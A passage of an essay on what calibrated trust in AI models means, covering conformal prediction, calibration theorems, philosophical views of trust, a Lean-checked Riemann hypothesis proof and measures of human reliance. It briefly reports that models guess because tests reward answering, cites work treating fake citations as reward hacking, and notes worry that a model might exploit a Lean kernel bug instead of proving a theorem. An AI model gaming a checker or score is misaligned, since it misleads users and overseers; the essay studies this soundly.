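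The theorems therefore give only limited support to the argument against the case-by-case reading. They explain why a model cannot know certain answers, but not why it would be unable to recognise which ones. A system with a perfect record of its training text could find that a particular branch line never appeared in it and decline to give a date. The claim that systems cannot separate their errors from their right answers rests mainly on measurements such as AUROC.

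### From averages to single cases

A defender of the case-by-case reading could argue that calibrated trust may require only the right probability for each output, given everything the user can observe about it, rather than knowledge of whether the output is right. But statisticians have found that even requirements of this kind are impossible to guarantee without assumptions about the data.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied predictions that take the form of a range. In their example, a doctor tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. A method called split conformal prediction can make such ranges right 95% of the time on average, however blood pressure behaves. The doctor first fits a prediction model to some past patients. She then applies it to, say, 99 other past patients and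 ranks them by how far the model missed. She uses the 95th smallest miss as the margin on either side of each new prediction. A new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so his miss has a 95% chance of falling within the margin.

But this guarantee covers patients as a whole. Suppose 4% of patients are under 25, and the doctor's ranges are wrong for all of them but right for 99% of everyone else. The ranges are then right 95% of the time, as promised, but they are useless to a 22-year-old patient.

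The patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like him. Earlier researchers proved that no useful method can provide this for every possible distribution of data. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike, a method with such a guarantee must produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average for almost every patient. The doctor has never seen anyone with exactly this patient's characteristics, so unless she assumes that similar patients respond similarly, she cannot use her records to rule out that he will respond quite differently.

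Barber and colleagues considered a compromise in which the ranges must be right 95% of the time for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however one defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges right 99.5% of the time overall, so that at most 0.5% of all patients get a wrong one. Even if all of these patients belong to a single group containing 10% of patients, only 5% of that group get a wrong range. This method makes the ranges much wider for everyone, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

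More is possible if the doctor chooses the groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, and has enough patients in each. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes a line of later work on such relaxed guarantees. The railway writer similarly keeps separate estimates for opening dates and passenger numbers.

These theorems are about numerical predictions, and they rule out only guarantees that hold whatever the data are like. A doctor who makes reasonable assumptions about similar patients can get a stronger guarantee, but it depends on those assumptions. Even a perfect guarantee for each patient would leave a 5% chance that the patient's range is wrong and no way to tell whether it is, so it would still fall short of what the case-by-case reading requires.

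### A second judge

The writer knows something about railways, so she might hope to catch the model's errors by combining its judgment with her own. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that confidence alone is not enough for her to do this safely.

Their theorem applies when two or more agents judge questions with two possible answers, and the aim is to get as many right as possible. Each agent gives a probability and is perfectly calibrated. A fixed rule then turns these probabilities into a final answer, without any information about how the agents' judgments relate to each other. Averaging the probabilities is one such rule, and following whichever agent is more confident is another. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate agent, whatever the questions are like. They proved that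 every reliable rule must always follow the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain. (When the chosen agent says exactly 50%, the rule can give either answer, so long as it always gives the same one.)

A small example, built in the same way as their proof, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the writer and the model each judge 32 statements, such as "this line was open by 1900", and each gives a probability that the statement is true:

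| Number of statements | Actually | Writer | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | False | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| 12 | True | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | True | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 3 | False | 25% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 12 | True | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | True | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |

The writer and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Each gives 80% to 15 statements, of which 12 are true, and 25% to four, of which one is true. Both are right whenever they are certain. If each calls a statement true when its probability is above 50%, each makes four mistakes. Averaging their probabilities produces six mistakes, two more than either makes alone, because it labels all six false statements true. Following the more confident of the two also produces six.

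The writer's 80% is accurate over all the statements to which she gives it, but the model gives 25% to three of those statements, and none of the three is true. Calibration describes each agent's record separately, whereas the writer needs to know how often statements are true when she gives them 80% and the model gives them 25%.

If she kept a joint record, she would notice that a statement is always false when one of them says 80% and the other 25%. If she then judged those statements false and otherwise followed whoever was certain, she would get all 32 right. The theorem doesn't cover her once she has this record, and Peng and colleagues recommend collecting such data. They also point to a simpler arrangement where one party normally decides and the other steps in only when it is certain of an error.

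The theorem has other limits. It shows that an unsafe rule will fail on some set of questions, not that it usually fails. It does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers. It also assumes that performance is measured by counting mistakes. If the aim is instead to keep the squared error of the probabilities low, averaging them never does worse than the worse agent. For the case-by-case reading, the theorem shows that two well-calibrated judges cannot always work out from their confidence alone which of them to believe.

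### Could the errors become identifiable?

The argument's second premise is that nobody has the information to separate right outputs from wrong ones. Whether that is true depends on what people and systems know at a given time, and it is false for some outputs. Anyone can check a short sum, and a user who learns that a model often gets passenger numbers wrong can separate its right answers from its wrong ones at least roughly. The argument only needs the premise to hold for many outputs, but how many is an open question.

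One reason to expect the number to fall is that models may already contain more information about their errors than anyone has extracted. Some researchers think language models develop internal representations of truth and that better probes will find them. Yona and colleagues welcome the search but doubt that a single representation covers the whole range of obscure facts. If they are wrong, AUROC could rise well above 0.85. Their main proposal is that models should express the uncertainty they have, which would be useful either way.

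Models may also fail to use the information they have because developers reward them for guessing. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the best score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, an earlier version of the test mentioned above. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy score was slightly lower.

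They also tested four leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In some runs, they told the models the penalty for a wrong answer. When that penalty equaled the points for three right answers, a model should have answered only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. All four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question, because over a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong.

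Each of the four models answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This improved all four models' results when the scoring rule was stated. On the ordinary version of the test, it reduced errors, but each model also lost some right answers, as one would expect if disagreement is an imperfect sign of error.

So part of what looks like missing information is a habit of guessing, though nobody knows how large a part. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis by Kalai and colleagues names both causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but does not separate them empirically. If the habit explained nearly all errors, better incentives could make most of them identifiable, and the second premise would be much weaker. The AUROC figures suggest the habit does not explain every error,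 because AUROC measures how well confidence ranks answers, regardless of the threshold a model uses for declining.

Models are also becoming more accurate. A model that gets 99 of the writer's 100 answers right is much more useful than one that gets 80, and she may sensibly accept everything it tells her. But she still can't pick out the wrong answer. Greater accuracy means fewer errors, but it doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to spot. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

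A system that declined to answer whenever it would otherwise be wrong would be an exception to the argument. Kalai and colleagues' database with a calculator is one, provided the database has no mistakes. A user who knew how it worked could rely on every answer and so meet the case-by-case standard. The argument is therefore limited to systems that answer open-ended questions and sometimes get them wrong in ways that neither they nor their users can detect. These include the AI models most people use.

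### An ideal that nobody reaches

The fourth premise, that an unattainable standard cannot define good trust, is open to a different objection. An aim can be useful even if it is never achieved, as when an airline aims for no accidents. By the same reasoning, users could aim to know which outputs are right.

Perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers is a reasonable goal for developers of confidence signals, and AUROC measures how far they are from it. Users could be graded similarly, by how often they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This is a sensible measure of skill, but a person can score well on it without knowing which of her judgments are mistaken.

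A definition of calibrated trust should also distinguish people who trust well from people who trust badly. The case-by-case reading puts the writer who checks passenger numbers in the same class as a colleague who copies everything without thinking, because both miss some errors. Grading them by how close they come to the ideal would separate them, but the standard would then be doing as well as the available information allows, which they can achieve.

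Pursuing an unreachable ideal can also lead to bad decisions. Someone who believes she must never rely on a wrong answer may discard every answer she doubts at all. With the third model, she would lose 32 right answers to avoid 18 wrong ones, and would still accept two wrong ones. If she cannot tolerate those two either, she has to check all 100 answers or stop using the model.

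## Whether trust presupposes not knowing

If the railway writer did check all 100 answers, she would know which were right, but she would no longer be trusting the model about any of them. This suggests another argument against the case-by-case reading, which applies even if a model's errors are easy to find. Trust matters only under uncertainty, so someone who knew exactly when a system was right would have no need to trust it. Perfect case-by-case calibration would therefore leave no trust to calibrate.

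### Between knowledge and ignorance

The idea is much older than AI. In *The sociology of secrecy and of secret societies* (1906), the German sociologist Georg Simmel placed trust between knowing a person and not knowing them. Trust needs some knowledge of the person as its basis, but complete knowledge would make it unnecessary. Marx and Muschert explain in *Simmel on Secrecy* that, in his view, people can never know each other completely, so they fill the gaps with what they suppose to be true.

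In *Trust and Power* (1979), Niklas Luhmann was more interested in what trust allows people to do. Someone who trusts can act on incomplete information by treating it as complete. Her expectations can also survive some disappointment, whereas an expectation held as certain collapses the first time it fails. For example, a writer who expects a model to get about 90 answers in 100 right can find a wrong date and still trust the model.

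For Mayer and colleagues, the risk comes from acting on trust, and knowledge removes that risk. Once the writer has confirmed an opening date in the company's records, the model can no longer mislead her about it, even if she would have been willing to accept it unchecked. *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (Alvarado, 2023) makes a similar point about markets, where trust would have no role if every transaction were fully transparent.

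The argument works only when the knowledge comes from somewhere other than the source being trusted. People know their date of birth because they trust their parents and the registrar, and knowing it does not make that trust unnecessary. Similarly, if the writer's only reason for thinking an answer right were the model's long record of success, she would still be trusting the model.

### Incoherent or merely superfluous

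Lee and See's definition of trust includes uncertainty, so "perfect case-by-case trust" is close to a contradiction. Someone who knew in every case whether to rely on a system would have no uncertainty left and, by that definition, would no longer be trusting it.

But the situation itself is not contradictory. Suppose a light beside each answer came on if and only if the answer was right. The writer could use every lit answer, discard the rest and never make a mistake. She would still need the model to supply the answers, but she would not need to trust it. (She would have to trust the light, unless she could check that too.) The argument therefore shows that perfect knowledge of each output would make trust in the model unnecessary, but not that such knowledge is impossible or not worth having.

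This is still a problem for the case-by-case reading as a definition of calibrated trust, because a person would fully meet the definition only when she had no need for trust. The rate reading avoids the problem, because a writer who knows that exactly 90 of 100 answers are right is still uncertain about each one. The responsive reading avoids it too, because evidence can change her trust only while there is something left to find out. The argument also doesn't imply that trust always shrinks as knowledge grows. If she checks 20 answers and finds 19 right, she should usually trust the model more.

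### Relying without trusting

Some philosophers would say that the writer never trusted the model. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual argument: something can be trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so on this view they cannot be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley, among others, have defended similar arguments.

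These philosophers think that calling a model either trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake, like giving a number a colour. People can still rely on a model, which means acting on the supposition that it will do something. They also rely on seat belts and heating systems.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which Lee and See's definition of trust does not include. Zanotti and colleagues point out that definitions like this have difficulty explaining how trust differs from relying on a laptop battery. One answer comes from *Caveat Usor*, a short conference-style abstract on trust in AI, which treats trust as an attitude of not questioning whether something is doing its job. People can have this attitude towards machines. It recommends that users also be vigilant, meaning disposed to start questioning when signs of malfunction appear. The Royal Majesty's officers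 trusted their GPS in this sense but were not vigilant enough.

If the reliance-only view is right, most of the calibration question remains. The railway writer still has 100 answers and must decide which to accept and which to check. But it would no longer make sense to ask whether she trusts the model's goodwill or sincerity to the right degree, because no degree would be right. Supporters of the view would still need a term for the expectation behind her decisions, since people sometimes rely on answers they doubt. "Confidence in the model's reliability" would work, and it already covers most of what Lee and See mean by trust.

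### The case for reliability scores

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, go further and argue that even if a morally trustworthy AI were possible, nobody would need it. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. The tool scores each case, and a wrong score can harm a child or a family. A score above a certain threshold makes an investigation mandatory. Below the threshold, a staff screener decides, using the score as one piece of evidence.

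If a morally perfect person replaced the tool, her goodness would not help the screener tell which of her scores were accurate. Predicting mistreatment takes knowledge of its causes, which good intentions do not supply, so an amoral system could be better at it.

Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is useful when someone's record is missing. If you ask your partner to cut your hair for the first time, you cannot call them reliable at it, but you know they care about you and will be careful. Trust fills the gap between what you know about their skill and what you ought to know. They argue that a system trained on cases with known outcomes leaves no such gap, because developers can measure how well it does. They therefore want the screening tool to report its confidence alongside its risk score, so that "18 out of 20" comes with, for example, 80% or 20% confidence, and preferably an explanation.

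The proposal is sensible, but it can't meet the standard they set for it. They define optimal calibration as relying on the AI when it is correct and departing from its advice when it is wrong, which is the case-by-case standard applied to reliance, and they say the user would then no longer be vulnerable. Even if the 80% figure were accurate, the screener would still be exposed to the one case in five where the score is wrong.

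They also confuse a score for a whole test with a score for a single case. Their leading example is F1, which they describe as "model confidence". F1 combines precision, the share of a system's alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real cases it catches. Suppose a tool raises 100 alarms, 80 of them right, and there were 160 real cases. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.62. That number is the same for every family, so a screener can't use it to judge how confident to be about a particular one. She needs a separate probability for each case, which some systems also produce.

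### New tasks and missing scores

Later that year, a critic replied in the same journal that scores leave out some of what a user needs to know. Every task is at least slightly new, because the cases a system is used on are never exactly those it was trained on. The training data may be old or represent some groups poorly, and people may deliberately feed the system misleading inputs. So some of the gap that Dorsch and Deroy found in the haircut case always remains.

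Someone also has to choose the scores, and a bad choice can mislead. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 reported cases, a child is in serious danger. A tool that never raises an alarm is right about the other 980, so its accuracy is 98%. But its recall is zero, because it misses every child who needs help. A screener who sees only the accuracy figure might think the tool works well. She has to trust the people who chose that figure, or the regulators and competitors who might expose them.

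The most serious objection concerns general-purpose models. Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained on data with known right answers, and they consider it bad engineering to use a system for tasks it was not trained on. But people use general-purpose models because these models can handle tasks nobody prepared them for. A benchmark result gives only a rough idea of how a model will do on any one of those tasks. The critic adds that users can't just limit such models to unimportant work, since it is often unclear in advance how much is at stake.

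The railway writer has no published score for her model on Belgian passenger numbers. She can estimate one by checking a sample, though a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Calibration is therefore still possible despite the objection, but the user has to do much of the work instead of the developer.

The critic concludes only that a morally trustworthy AI could still have some use where scores give no guidance. I think the objections to scores are stronger than this conclusion. Goodwill does not supply competence, so it would not correct outdated training data. Still, a sincere adviser who noticed that a case was unusual would mention it, and one with integrity would behave the same way in a test as in use. Skill alone guarantees neither, although developers might get the same benefits from a system that reported its doubts and behaved consistently but had no moral understanding.

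### Trust as less checking

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tries to keep both "reliance" and "trust" by treating reliance as the basic relationship and trust as a property of it that comes in degrees. Trust is higher when a person spends less effort monitoring the system, or when she is more confident that it will succeed and so expects to gain more from it.

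His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob accepts the system's correct predictions and rejects its wrong ones as well as his colleagues do, but he trusts it much less than they do. He studies its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface.

Ferrario calls reliance "appropriate" when the user accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one, and "calibrated" when it results from a correct assessment of what the system can do. Because even a good system sometimes makes errors, Bob's reliance can be calibrated and still lead him to accept a wrong prediction. The case-by-case reading removes this useful distinction.

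The account only partly fits Simmel's claim. If Bob checked every X-ray so thoroughly that he no longer used the prediction, he would have stopped relying on the system, and there would be no reliance for trust to be a property of. But if he somehow became certain that the system was right without monitoring it, his trust would apparently be at its highest, whereas Simmel would say he no longer needed any. So whether knowledge removes trust or completes it depends partly on how trust is defined. On either view, Bob no longer has to decide whether to check.

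Ferrario also remarks that users usually cannot know whether a prediction is accurate when they have to act on it, and that if they could, they would not need AI support. That is true of Bob's X-rays, but not of problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to check.

### A proof that readers need not take on trust

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months. But nobody has to read it to know that it is correct. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive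 check, normally by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof.

None of this depends on how often Claude is right. If it had produced 99 faulty proofs first, the checkers should have rejected them all, and the hundredth would be no less certain. A reader can know that this particular output is correct, as the case-by-case reading requires, without estimating the model's reliability. The model was needed to produce the proof, but the reader doesn't need to trust the model, as expected from the argument from Simmel.

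The reader does have to trust the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the two lines as a meaningful statement but would not accept a proof of them. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof. The code can also differ from the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

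The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because nobody had written its formal statement to suit Claude's argument. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), over a year before the proof. By contrast, a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

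The checker can also be wrong. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof. People began to worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Using several checkers reduces the danger, because a false proof would have to get past all of them.

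One of those checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Trusting the result does not require trusting Claude, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and other people's checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

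Most readers won't run any of these programs. They rely on the Lean and Mathlib communities, who report that dozens of people compiled the code and that experts vetted the statement. These communities are made up of people with motives and obligations, so even philosophers who think AI can't be trusted could call this reliance trust.

### Outputs without a complete check

The certificate covers the theorem but not explanations of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 numbered hypotheses, proves none of them outright, and takes some of what it needs from the Lean version. Someone who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, not just that it is, still has to judge explanations that no proof checker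 has verified.

Lean can settle the matter because success is defined exactly and a wrong output should never pass the check. A few everyday outputs also meet both conditions. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, or a completed sudoku by checking its rows, columns and boxes. Computer code is harder to check, because tests try only some of the possible inputs, and a formal proof that code meets its specification covers every input but not requirements left out of the specification by mistake.

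The writer's opening dates are exact enough to check, but her other source may contain the same mistake as the model, and looking up each date takes time. Passenger numbers also depend on what the company counted as a passenger. She can reduce her uncertainty about these answers, often greatly, but she will still be less certain than someone who has checked a proof in Lean.

The screener doesn't have even that when she needs it. Her tool predicts whether child welfare services will become involved with a family over the long term. She learns the outcome only after she has made her decision, and her decision may change it. Advice on whether to take a job is harder still to judge, because people can disagree even years later about what good advice would have been. In these cases, a person has to act while she is somewhere between knowledge and ignorance, and she still has to decide how far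 to rely on the model.

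## Calibrated trust and calibrated trusting behaviour

How far to rely on a model depends on how often it is right, how serious a mistake would be for the user, and how long the answer would take to look up. The railway writer may therefore know that about 90 of the model's 100 answers are correct and still not know what to do with the next one.

Calibrated trust is an attitude on both the rate reading and the responsive reading, while calibrated trusting behaviour is a way of acting. The writer's trusting behaviour is calibrated if she accepts, checks or discards answers in a way that suits her evidence, the stakes, and the time and effort that checking takes.

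Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee calibrated behaviour, or the reverse. Suppose someone correctly expects one in ten of a model's answers to be wrong, but finds checking tedious and copies the passenger figure that opens her summary without looking it up. Her behaviour is poorly calibrated even though her trust is not. Someone else believes the model never makes mistakes, but his employer won't publish a headline figure without a second source, so he checks the figures that matter most. He behaves sensibly despite trusting the model far too much.

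### When attitudes and actions diverge

Everett and colleagues collected evidence that people's trust in AI systems does not always match their behaviour. In many studies, people report trusting a system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or because using the system seems risky. Researchers have paid less attention to people who follow a system they say they don't trust. The best evidence for this behaviour comes from moral advice.

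In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. A language model wrote all the advice, but the researchers told participants that it came from either a language model or a human philosopher. Participants rated the human advisers as more trustworthy, yet both kinds of adviser changed their judgments equally. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found a similar pattern. People trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues report that this shift was about as large as the shift towards human advice.

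In a second experiment, Landes and colleagues had participants talk to a real language model that gave either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. The quality of this earlier advice did not affect how much the model's later advice persuaded participants, and neither did how trustworthy they judged the model. A third experiment varied the reasons the model gave. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none, but absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

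These experiments cannot show whether anyone followed the advice too much or too little, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. Everett and colleagues also point out that many researchers would call this kind of influence persuasion, which doesn't require trust, since a person can accept a good argument from someone she thinks is a liar. But that explanation fits poorly with the third experiment, where advice with no argument influenced people just as much.

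Other research also finds a gap between stated trust and behaviour. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study in which participants from India had more trust in the abilities of human experts and those from OECD countries had more in AI advisers, but neither group showed much preference for either kind of advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

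People can follow a system for reasons other than trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that they examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they already agree with its conclusion. They may also find it convenient to blame a machine. Everett and colleagues cite a die-rolling experiment in which people were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat widespread use of AI as evidence that the public trusts it.

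### When to accept and when to check

A simple rule shows how behaviour should depend on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a check that finds every error. If the user accepts the answer unchecked, her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If she checks it, she pays *c* whether or not it was right. So she should accept it unchecked when

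*(1 − p)L < c*

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and checking an answer costs £2. If an error would cost £10, accepting the answer unchecked has an expected loss of £0.50, so checking is not worth it. If an error would cost £1,000, the expected loss is £50, so the user should check. Checking and accepting have the same expected cost when an error would cost £40.

Now compare three users of this model. One correctly believes that it is right 95% of the time, one believes 70%, and one believes 99%:

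| Loss from an error | Believes 95% (correct) | Believes 70% | Believes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accepts | Checks | Accepts |
| 100 | Checks | Checks | Accepts |
| 1,000 | Checks | Checks | Checks |

The user who believes 70% wastes effort when an error would mean a loss of 10, because she spends 2 on a check to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. But she acts correctly at 100 and 1,000. She starts checking at a loss of about 6.7, while someone with the right estimate would start at 40, so her mistaken belief changes what she does only between those two values. The user who believes 99% starts checking at 200, and so wrongly skips the check only when the loss is between 40 and 200.

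A user can estimate a model's reliability correctly and still have a bad rule for when to rely on it. Suppose she knows that the model is right 95% of the time, and she accepts any answer from a source that is more than 90% reliable. If an error would cost her 1,000, she loses 50 on average by accepting an answer that she could have checked for 2.

The rule depends on how often the model is wrong, so the railway writer doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. Checking an answer takes her ten minutes. If the model gets 69 of 70 dates and companies right, she should look one up only if a mistake would cause her more than 700 minutes of trouble, or nearly 12 hours. For passenger numbers, where the model gets 21 of 30 right, the threshold is about 33 minutes.

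A user often doesn't need to know a model's accuracy precisely to decide when to check its answers. After 19 right answers in 20, the accuracy could still be anywhere from 75% to 99.9%. If the loss from checking is 2, checking becomes worthwhile once the loss from an error passes a threshold somewhere between 8 and 2,000. She can still accept the answer when the loss from an error would be 5 and check it when the loss would be 5,000. A better estimate would help her only when the loss is between 8 and 2,000.

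### What the rule leaves out

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches 80% of them, it prevents only 80% of the expected loss, and the stake above which checking is worthwhile in the example rises from 40 to 50. Some risk also remains when checking is clearly worthwhile. With 1,000 at stake, the user spends 2 on the check and still has an expected loss of 10 from the errors it misses. The hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty could catch almost no errors, because it used the same GPS receiver.

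A check may also be able to confirm a right answer but not expose a wrong one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes an AI that answers whether a maze has a way out and draws the path as its explanation. If the path works, the answer must be right. If it runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be right because the maze may have another way out.

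The rule also omits the option of doing without the answer. The railway writer could leave a minor passenger number out of her report, which might be better than either checking it or risking a mistake. The rule also treats each decision as separate, but an early check tells her something about the model's accuracy as well as about one answer, so it is more useful than the formula implies. Several errors together can also do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, because readers may forgive one wrong date but dismiss a report with six.

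Someone other than the user may bear the loss. A child welfare screener spends her own time on checks, while a family suffers if she accepts a wrong score. If she considered only the effects on herself, she would check too little. In many cases nobody can put a number on the loss.

### Good decisions with bad results

Suppose the user accepts 100 answers from the model that is right 95% of the time, with 10 at stake on each. About five are wrong, so she loses about 50. Checking them all would have cost 200. Accepting them was the right policy, but anyone judging only by the results would count about five of her decisions as mistakes.

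Fok and Weld call this way of judging "outcome-graded". Reliance counts as appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. They object that this makes good judgment depend on luck. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world and has a bad result did not choose badly. A bank might also receive two identical loan applications, and an AI might predict that each borrower will probably repay. If one repays and the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate for the first application and inappropriate for the second, though nobody could have told them apart.

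Their alternative, "strategy-graded" reliance, is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it is more likely than she is to be right. How likely that is depends on what she knows. She may have only the system's overall record, or she may also know about the particular case, as photographers know that automatic exposure often fails in snow. She may also learn something from the recommendation itself. If a system hardly ever raises a false alarm, she can accept its alarms and save her effort for the cases it clears.

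This standard has to include evidence the person had and ignored. Judged only by her own estimate, the user who believes 70% is right to check when an error would mean a loss of 10. But if she had the model's record, the check was unnecessary. The standard also counts against the Royal Majesty's officers, who did not act on the warning signs they had.

It is less clear how hard a person should look for further evidence. Looking takes time, so it makes sense to look harder when more is at stake. Grading a person's strategy is fairer than grading the outcome, but it is harder to do because someone has to decide what the person could reasonably have known.

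### Scoring users by outcomes

Most experimenters judge reliance by outcomes because they know which advice was right but can only guess what each participant could have known. Good and bad luck also partly cancel out over many decisions.

The simplest scores count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that such counts don't distinguish relying on an AI from agreeing with it. If the railway writer already thought a line opened in 1850 and the model gives the same year, her final answer doesn't show whether the model influenced her.

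They therefore ask people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and they count only cases where the first decision and the advice differed. This gives two scores:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept her own answer.

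Other researchers use different names for the same behaviour. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that someone who gives up a wrong answer to follow correct AI advice shows "correct AI reliance" in this scheme but "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

A perfect user would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues call this a theoretical goal that people will probably never reach, because some errors are random and no one could learn to recognise them.

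Suppose a user answering yes-or-no questions cannot tell right advice from wrong, and switches to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it disagrees with her. She will switch in about 30% of the cases where the advice is right and about 30% of the cases where it is wrong, so she scores about 30% on AI reliance and 70% on self-reliance. If she always switched, she would score 100% and 0%. However often she switches, the two scores add up to about 100%, so she can raise one only by lowering the other. A total clearly above 100% is evidence that a user can tell right advice from wrong.

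By this test, Schemmer and colleagues' results are weaker than they suggested. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and those who saw only the AI's verdict scored 29.6% on AI reliance and 71.9% on self-reliance. The total, 101.5%, is about what they would have scored by switching to the AI's verdict at random in three disagreements out of ten, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI, and their total of about 108% suggests that they could tell right advice from wrong slightly better than chance. Average trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so any change in behaviour happened without a measurable change in attitude.

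Perfect scores wouldn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people labelling images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell exactly when it is right and follow it only then. Working alone, the first person is right 80% of the time and the second 50%. With the AI's help, they reach 82% and 55%. The second person still makes far more mistakes, even though both rely on the AI perfectly.

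### Following too often or in the wrong cases

People can score better just by following the AI more often, if it is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the paper cautions that the gain does not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

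Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two effects in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she follows it. They then ask how well an ideal decision-maker with the same information could have done, first when free to choose any reliance level and then when held to that person's level.

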